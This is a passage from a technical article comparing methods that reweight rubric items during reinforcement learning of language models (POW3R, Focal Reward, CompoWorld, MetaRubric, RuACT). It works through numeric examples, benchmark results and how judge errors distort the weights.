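| Whitened weight | 1 / √(p(1 − p)) | 3.6 |
| Entropy weight, τ = 2 | exp(−H/2) | 1.3 |
| RRT's local weight | φ(u) / (P(1 − P)) | 1.5 |
| RRT's information | φ(u)² / (P(1 − P)) | 0.19 |
| Variance | p(1 − p) | 0.08 |

The results range from 0.08 to 3.6, and none of the formulas depends on the fact that the first item concerns an overdose. If the two items swapped pass rates, they would also swap weights. Some formulas give more weight to the overdose item because failures are rare, but they would give the same weight to a trivial item with the same pass rate.

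The information row matters when judging is expensive, because RRT can save money by having the judge mark only the items expected to reveal the most about quality. In the experiments, marking half the items this way kept the average score within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging. But if RRT has to choose between these two items, it has the judge mark the formatting and skip the overdose check, so an answer that recommends an overdose loses no points for it.

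If each answer independently has a 98% chance of avoiding an overdose, all eight answers in a small sample avoid it 85% of the time. The overdose item then has no variance in that sample, so its whitened weight is undefined.

One solution is for experts to set a minimum weight for critical items, such as those about overdoses, and for the judge to mark those items every time. Statistical methods could then correct for overlap and unreliable marking among the other items.

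## Weights that change during training

A fixed weight stays the same even if the policy's pass rate on the item rises from 5% to 95%. Adaptive schemes recalculate the weights from the policy's recent answers. The most detailed study of this idea is on POW3R (policy-aware rubric reward), which Tyagi and colleagues at Scale AI published on 19 May 2026. POW3R changes the training weights but not the grading weights.

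### How much weight falls on inactive items

Tyagi and colleagues first measured how much of a rubric's weight was on items that an untrained policy could not learn from. Two policies, Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 3 12B, answered 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and from the company's multimodal dataset, which pairs each question with an image. GPT-5.4-mini graded every answer on every rubric item.

Depending on the policy and the dataset, 17–26% of items were saturated and 20–33% were dead. These inactive items held 45–51% of the weight within their categories. An item's human weight was almost uncorrelated with the variance of its verdicts, and about half of the heaviest items had no variance. The share of items with mixed verdicts was similar for light, medium and heavy items, at 50–52% in the multimodal set and 55–59% in HealthBench.

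### One POW3R update with numbers

POW3R builds on a category-balanced reward. Each item belongs to a category, such as completeness or truthfulness. The program takes the weighted average of the verdicts in each category, then averages the categories equally. POW3R multiplies each item's human weight by a factor that it updates like this:

1. Every factor starts at 1. All 16 answers to a prompt use the same factors.
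2. After each epoch (one pass through the training prompts), the program calculates the item's spread, √(variance + 0.0001).
3. It divides this spread by the weighted average spread in the item's category.
4. It averages the result with 1 and limits it to between 0.67 and 1.5. This is the target.
5. The new factor is 80% of the old factor plus 20% of the target.
6. In the next epoch, the program divides by the new total weight in each category, so every category keeps an equal share of the reward.

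If fewer than 12 of the 16 verdicts on an item are valid, the item keeps its old factor. For HealthBench, the program rewords penalty items as faults to avoid, because the formula requires positive weights.

Suppose one category has three items.

| Quantity | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human weight | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Answers that meet it | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Spread | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
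| Spread ÷ category average of 0.22 | 0.05 | 2.26 | 1.50 |
| Target | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Factor after one update | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Share of category weight before | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share after one update | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| Share after many updates with the same verdicts | 32% | 43% | 24% |

Taking weight from item A has no direct effect on learning, because a saturated item doesn't affect the advantages at any weight. If this were the only category, only the ratio of B's weight to C's would matter, and it would rise from 1.5 to 1.8. In a rubric with several categories, B and C also gain influence relative to items in other categories, because their share of this category's weight rises from half to 68%.

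Item B also ends up heavier than item A, although people gave A the higher weight. POW3R can reverse the order of any two items in a category if the heavier item's original weight is less than about 2.2 times the lighter one's.

When Tyagi and colleagues applied the factors to the answers from their diagnostic, the share of weight on inactive items fell by 8 percentage points in the multimodal set and 12 in HealthBench. The standard deviation of the rewards within a group rose by 25–37%. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so a wider spread alone doesn't produce larger updates. Changing the weights can help when answers with different verdicts have equal total rewards, because it can break the tie.

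POW3R gives extra weight to items that about half the answers meet, which already have the most influence under ordinary GRPO. GDPO has the opposite effect and favours items that almost all or almost no answers meet.

### Five rewards under one training recipe

Tyagi and colleagues trained six policies with GRPO for up to 664 updates, changing only how they converted the verdicts into a reward. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the answer meets every required item (or, on HealthBench, gets a perfect score) and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.4-nano graded the answers during training, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the final policies with fixed weights.

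Each cell gives the average rubric score, followed in brackets by strict completion, which is the percentage of answers that would earn the all-or-nothing reward. Results for trained models are averages of three runs. The HealthBench test used 500 difficult conversations, and the multimodal test used 1,000 prompts.

| Training reward | HealthBench, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench, Qwen3-8B | HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B | Multimodal, Qwen3-VL-4B | Multimodal, Qwen3-VL-8B | Multimodal, Gemma 3 4B |
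|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.0 (4.2) | 27.8 (4.4) | 24.3 (2.4) | 42.6 (14.7) | 46.8 (18.4) | 34.1 (7.7) |
| All-or-nothing | 27.8 (4.0) | 27.9 (4.4) | 24.2 (2.2) | 42.8 (14.6) | 47.0 (18.3) | 33.9 (7.6) |
| Static weights | 29.6 (3.8) | 29.9 (4.5) | 25.4 (2.8) | 47.1 (17.9) | 49.5 (20.7) | 35.8 (8.5) |
| Category-balanced | 30.5 (4.6) | 30.7 (4.8) | 27.1 (2.6) | 47.9 (18.7) | 50.4 (21.6) | 36.7 (9.4) |
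| POW3R | 32.7 (5.4) | 31.5 (4.6) | 28.1 (2.7) | 48.8 (20.2) | 51.6 (22.6) | 37.8 (10.3) |

POW3R had the highest average score for each of the six policies. On average, static weights added 2.3 points to the untrained score, balancing the categories added another 1.0, and changing the weights during training added another 1.2. The results have no error bars, but the three rewards ranked in the same order for every policy, which is stronger evidence than any single gap.

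The all-or-nothing reward taught the policies almost nothing. Few answers met every requirement, so most groups probably received equal rewards.

On strict completion, POW3R scored 0.2 points below the category-balanced reward with Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, and 0.1 points below static weights with Gemma. In a test of 500 conversations, these gaps amount to one conversation or less. Even POW3R's 0.8-point lead with Qwen3-4B amounts to only four conversations. Its multimodal leads of 0.9 to 1.5 points are more convincing.

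The paper's main result is that POW3R won 24 of 30 comparisons. It won 10 of the 12 comparisons on rubric measures. The other 18 comparisons used external image benchmarks, where most differences were small.

For Qwen3-VL-4B, POW3R improved most over the other rewards in visual perception, visual reasoning, truthfulness, completeness and instruction following. It improved least in writing style, where all three partial-credit rewards scored within about a point of each other. The untrained policy already met most style items, so those items had the least variation for POW3R to use.

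### Did the changing weights cause the speed-up?

Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R needed 2.5 to 4 times fewer updates to reach the same scores as static weights or the category-balanced reward, whichever was slower. Compared with the faster of the two, it needed 2 to 3.5 times fewer. With Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, POW3R reached a validation score of 46.0 at update 83, static weights at update 249, and the category-balanced reward at update 332. These figures are approximate because the researchers measured validation scores only every 83 updates.

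This lead appeared earlier than the paper's description would predict. All the factors stay at 1 during the first epoch, so POW3R and the category-balanced reward should be identical until the second. The listed batch settings imply at most 32 prompts per update, so an epoch of 8,000 training prompts would take at least 250 updates. But POW3R was already ahead at update 83 and had passed every threshold in the comparison by update 249. Either the program updated the factors more often than the paper describes, or something else caused the early lead, such as variation between runs.

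The factors also varied little, with an average standard deviation within a category of between 0.06 and 0.09 over training. If the factors were unrelated to the verdicts, Rozeboom's formula would give a correlation above 0.99 between rewards with and without them. POW3R favours items whose verdicts vary, so its effect should be larger than this correlation suggests, but a large speed-up from such a small change would still be surprising.

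### Four rules for moving weight

POW3R favours items that currently separate the answers. Three other schemes, all from 2026, favour items that the policy still fails.

*Focal Reward* shifts weight away from items that are close to saturation. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 on every item, and the program averages each item's scores, counting high-reward answers more. It divides this average by 10 to get the item's saturation P, then multiplies the item's starting weight by (1 − P + ε)², where ε is a small constant. It then rescales the weights to keep their total the same.

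*CompoWorld* trains agents on tasks that involve several online services. It ignores human weights and sets

w_j = 0.01 + (1 − p_j)

where p_j is the item's pass rate in the current rollout group. Both schemes recalculate the weights for every group.

The next table compares the rules on five items that start with equal weights and are met by 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8 of eight answers. It uses the pass rate as the saturation for *Focal Reward*, omits the small constant, and uses POW3R's target factors within one category. "Pull" is the weight times the variance of the verdicts, which determines how strongly the item affects the policy. All values are relative to the item that half the answers meet.

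| Rule | Weight, 0 of 8 | Weight, 1 of 8 | Weight, 7 of 8 | Weight, 8 of 8 | Pull, 1 of 8 | Pull, 7 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| POW3R | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| *CompoWorld* | 1.98 | 1.74 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| *Focal Reward* | 4.00 | 3.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.03 |

POW3R weights rare successes and rare failures equally, while the other two methods give much more weight to rare successes. The other two also give the most weight to dead items, which contribute nothing to the training signal. In a flat rubric this does no harm, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes up for the lost weight.

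*MetaRubric* adjusts weights for groups of items, because most items appear in only one rubric and provide too little data on their own. It groups items by four severity classes: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication (something the answer must not do). The training prompts come in pairs that differ in one important fact, and the method divides each class further by how its items change between the two prompts.

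After each stage of training, a separate grading pass measures how often the policy fails each group of items. The weight of an item is then

w = base weight of its class × exp(τ)

where τ starts at 0 for every group. If a group's failure rate is above the average, its τ rises by a fixed multiple of the difference. If the rate is below average, τ falls by the same rule. Three limits protect the original priorities:

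- No group can outweigh a comparable group in a higher severity class.
- τ cannot exceed the logarithm of the smallest ratio between neighbouring base weights, in either direction.
- The average τ stays at zero.

Suppose the base weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The second limit keeps each weight between half and twice its base value. Without the first limit, a nice-to-have item could double to 2 while a should-have item fell to 1, reversing their order, and POW3R has nothing to prevent this.

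### Results for the three other schemes

*Focal Reward* tested its method starting from equal weights and from weights that GPT-4o assigned, and compared both versions with keeping each set of weights fixed. Using the better version for each model, the average score across six benchmarks rose from 43.5 with the better fixed weights to 45.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58.6 to 60.0 for Qwen3-8B, and from 66.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-30B. The version that started from GPT-4o's weights beat both sets of fixed weights on all 18 model-benchmark pairs, and the version that started from equal weights did so on 17.

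The method produced similar final weights whether it started from equal weights or from GPT-4o's weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The paper presents this as robustness, but it also means that the starting weights had little influence on the result. That would be a drawback if an expert had chosen the starting weights carefully.

In *CompoWorld*, the reweighted run overtook the uniform run at about step 50 and led by about 0.09 at step 140. The paper doesn't report how the uniform run did on outside benchmarks. Across eight benchmarks, reinforcement learning added an average of only 1.2 points to a model already trained on successful examples. The new reward was meant to help agents complete whole tasks, but after reinforcement learning, the share of tasks completed on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, went from 32.7% to 32.3%.

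*MetaRubric* changes the weights of rubric items during training. Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench Hard was 13.0 with this method and 10.6 with ordinary GRPO. The method also rewords items, checks the evidence for each verdict and adds a question-answering reward, so the gain isn't due to the weights alone. Freezing both the weights and the wording lowered the score by 3.2 points, to below that of ordinary GRPO. Changing the weights mattered more than rewording on a dental X-ray benchmark, but rewording mattered more on HealthBench. Each configuration had only one training run.

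Two experiments suggest the weights need to keep changing. When *Focal Reward* calculated its weights once and then froze them, Qwen2.5-7B's average on four general benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 46.0, about the same as with fixed equal weights. *MetaRubric* retrained Qwen3-4B from the start with the final rubric, and the model's HealthBench Hard accuracy score rose only from 8.8 to 9.0. Weights that suit a partly trained policy may work poorly for an untrained one.

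### Teaching dead items and splitting saturated ones

No weight can separate answers that all get the same verdict on an item. *RuACT* (2026) found that such uniform verdicts remained common throughout training of Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, with eight answers per prompt. Of 122,768 observations, each covering one item in one rollout group, 25% were dead (every answer failed the item) and 36% were saturated (every answer passed). The combined share was still around 60% at later checkpoints.

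With 64 new attempts, the untrained policy met only 21% of the dead items at least once. However, when the researchers added an item's text to the prompt, the share of answers that met it rose from 1% to 91%. The policy could usually produce the missing behaviour but rarely did so unless the prompt asked for it.

Saturated items, which every answer passed, had a different problem. They did not capture differences in quality among the answers, which an independent judge found in 71% of cases.

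*RuACT* therefore uses two methods:

- **For dead items:** a frozen copy of the policy sees up to three of the heaviest dead items in its prompt. If its answer scores higher than every ordinary answer, the policy learns to imitate the copy's word predictions on the best ordinary answer.
- **For saturated items:** a model splits the item into narrower ones. The program keeps up to three that only some answers meet and gives them half of the original item's weight.

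The next table gives average scores on two medical and two scientific benchmarks. The reweighting run used the researchers' own scheme, based on POW3R.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 56.5 |
| Reweighting | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| *RuACT* | 47.2 | 59.1 |

This is also the closest thing to an independent test of POW3R. Reweighting gained 0.8 points over GRPO with the larger policy. With the smaller one, it gained only 0.2 points and did worse than GRPO on both medical benchmarks.

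Dead items can also start being met without special treatment. After 200 updates of ordinary GRPO, the policy met 35% of the initially dead items in at least one of eight new answers, and *RuACT* raised this to 43%. Evidently, learning one behaviour can make others more likely. Some of the recovery would have happened by chance, because the untrained policy met 17% of such items in 32 new attempts.

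### Do mastered items decay?

If an item's weight falls once the policy meets it, the policy might stop meeting it. The adaptive schemes partly guard against this, because the weight rises again when the policy starts failing the item again. POW3R never lets a factor fall below 0.67, and *CompoWorld* adds 0.01 to every weight so that none reaches zero.

*Focal Reward* sorted items by the untrained model's scores to test for decay. Across three models and two domains, its method raised the pass rate on hard items by 5.1 to 10.4 percentage points compared with fixed weights. The pass rate on easy items changed by between −0.4 and +0.8 points, which suggests that easy items as a group do not decay much. The answers were also 17–32% shorter, so the improvement on hard items didn't come from writing more.

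An average over easy items could still hide a rare but dangerous failure. In the earlier example, where 98% of answers avoid recommending an overdose and 50% meet a formatting item, *CompoWorld*'s formula gives the overdose item a weight of 0.03 and the formatting item 0.51, so formatting counts for 17 times as much. If experts had given the overdose item 10 points and the formatting item 2, POW3R would keep the overdose item at 6.7 or more and the formatting item at 3 or less. *MetaRubric* would also keep the overdose item ahead if it were in a higher severity class and the two items were otherwise comparable. These limits on reweighting matter most for items whose failures are rare and serious.

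### Judge errors that look like progress or difficulty

POW3R can't distinguish verdicts that vary because the answers differ from verdicts that vary because the judge is inconsistent. In the earlier example, all 16 answers met item A, and its target factor was 0.67. If the judge wrongly fails one answer on item A, that target rises to 0.86 and item B's falls from 1.50 to 1.24. If the judge marked an item at random, about half the answers would pass, and POW3R would treat the item as highly informative.

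Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judge bias would also affect their factors, but they note that the ranking of the reward methods remained stable across two levels of judge. Their training judge agreed with a stronger reference judge on 91.4% of verdicts. Limiting the factors and updating them slowly also reduces the effect of a single error, but neither corrects a judge that is unreliable on the same item in every epoch.

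*RuACT* provides direct evidence that more variation in rewards isn't always better. Its narrower items increased the share of answer pairs with different rewards from 66% to 89%, and agreement with an independent judge of quality rose from 58% to 61%. Shuffling the narrower items raised the share to 90% but lowered agreement to 54%.

A lenient judge can cause the opposite problem by making a failed item look mastered. *MetaRubric* took 1,000 answers that had passed an item and removed the content that the item required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of the cases where it had credited the original, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70%. With a judge this lenient, all four rules would shift weight away from an item that the policy doesn't meet, or give it too little extra weight.

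*MetaRubric* addresses this by giving each item three scores, for whether the answer satisfies the item, contains the required content and supports its claims. It uses only the lowest score. Removing these evidence checks reduced results by 1.2 points on HealthBench Hard and 2.6 on the dental benchmark. *CompoWorld* avoids most of the problem because programs check whether the agent made the required changes, but programs can rarely check medical advice or essays this way.

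### Reading a reward that keeps moving

When weights change during training, the training reward can fall while the policy improves. Suppose a two-item rubric uses *CompoWorld*'s formula, and the pass rate on the first item rises from 50% to 90% while the pass rate on the second stays at 30%. The fraction of items met rises from 0.40 to 0.60, but the reweighted reward falls from 0.384 to 0.380 because most of the weight is now on the second item.

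This makes *CompoWorld*'s own comparison harder to interpret. The reweighted run started about 0.05 below the uniform run, although both presumably began with the same model. This is possibly because *CompoWorld* scored each run with its own reward. The reweighted reward can never exceed the uniform one for the same verdicts, so the reweighted run's later lead of 0.09 would then understate the improvement. If both runs used the same score, the initial gap was probably noise, and noise of that size would make the later lead less convincing.

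A rising reward can also mislead when the weights are fixed. In *MetaRubric*'s tests of ordinary GRPO, the training reward rose while the policy met less of the rubric, according to a panel of three stronger judges. Tyagi and colleagues measure progress on held-out prompts with a more accurate judge than the one used in training, and with fixed human weights so that the scale doesn't change.
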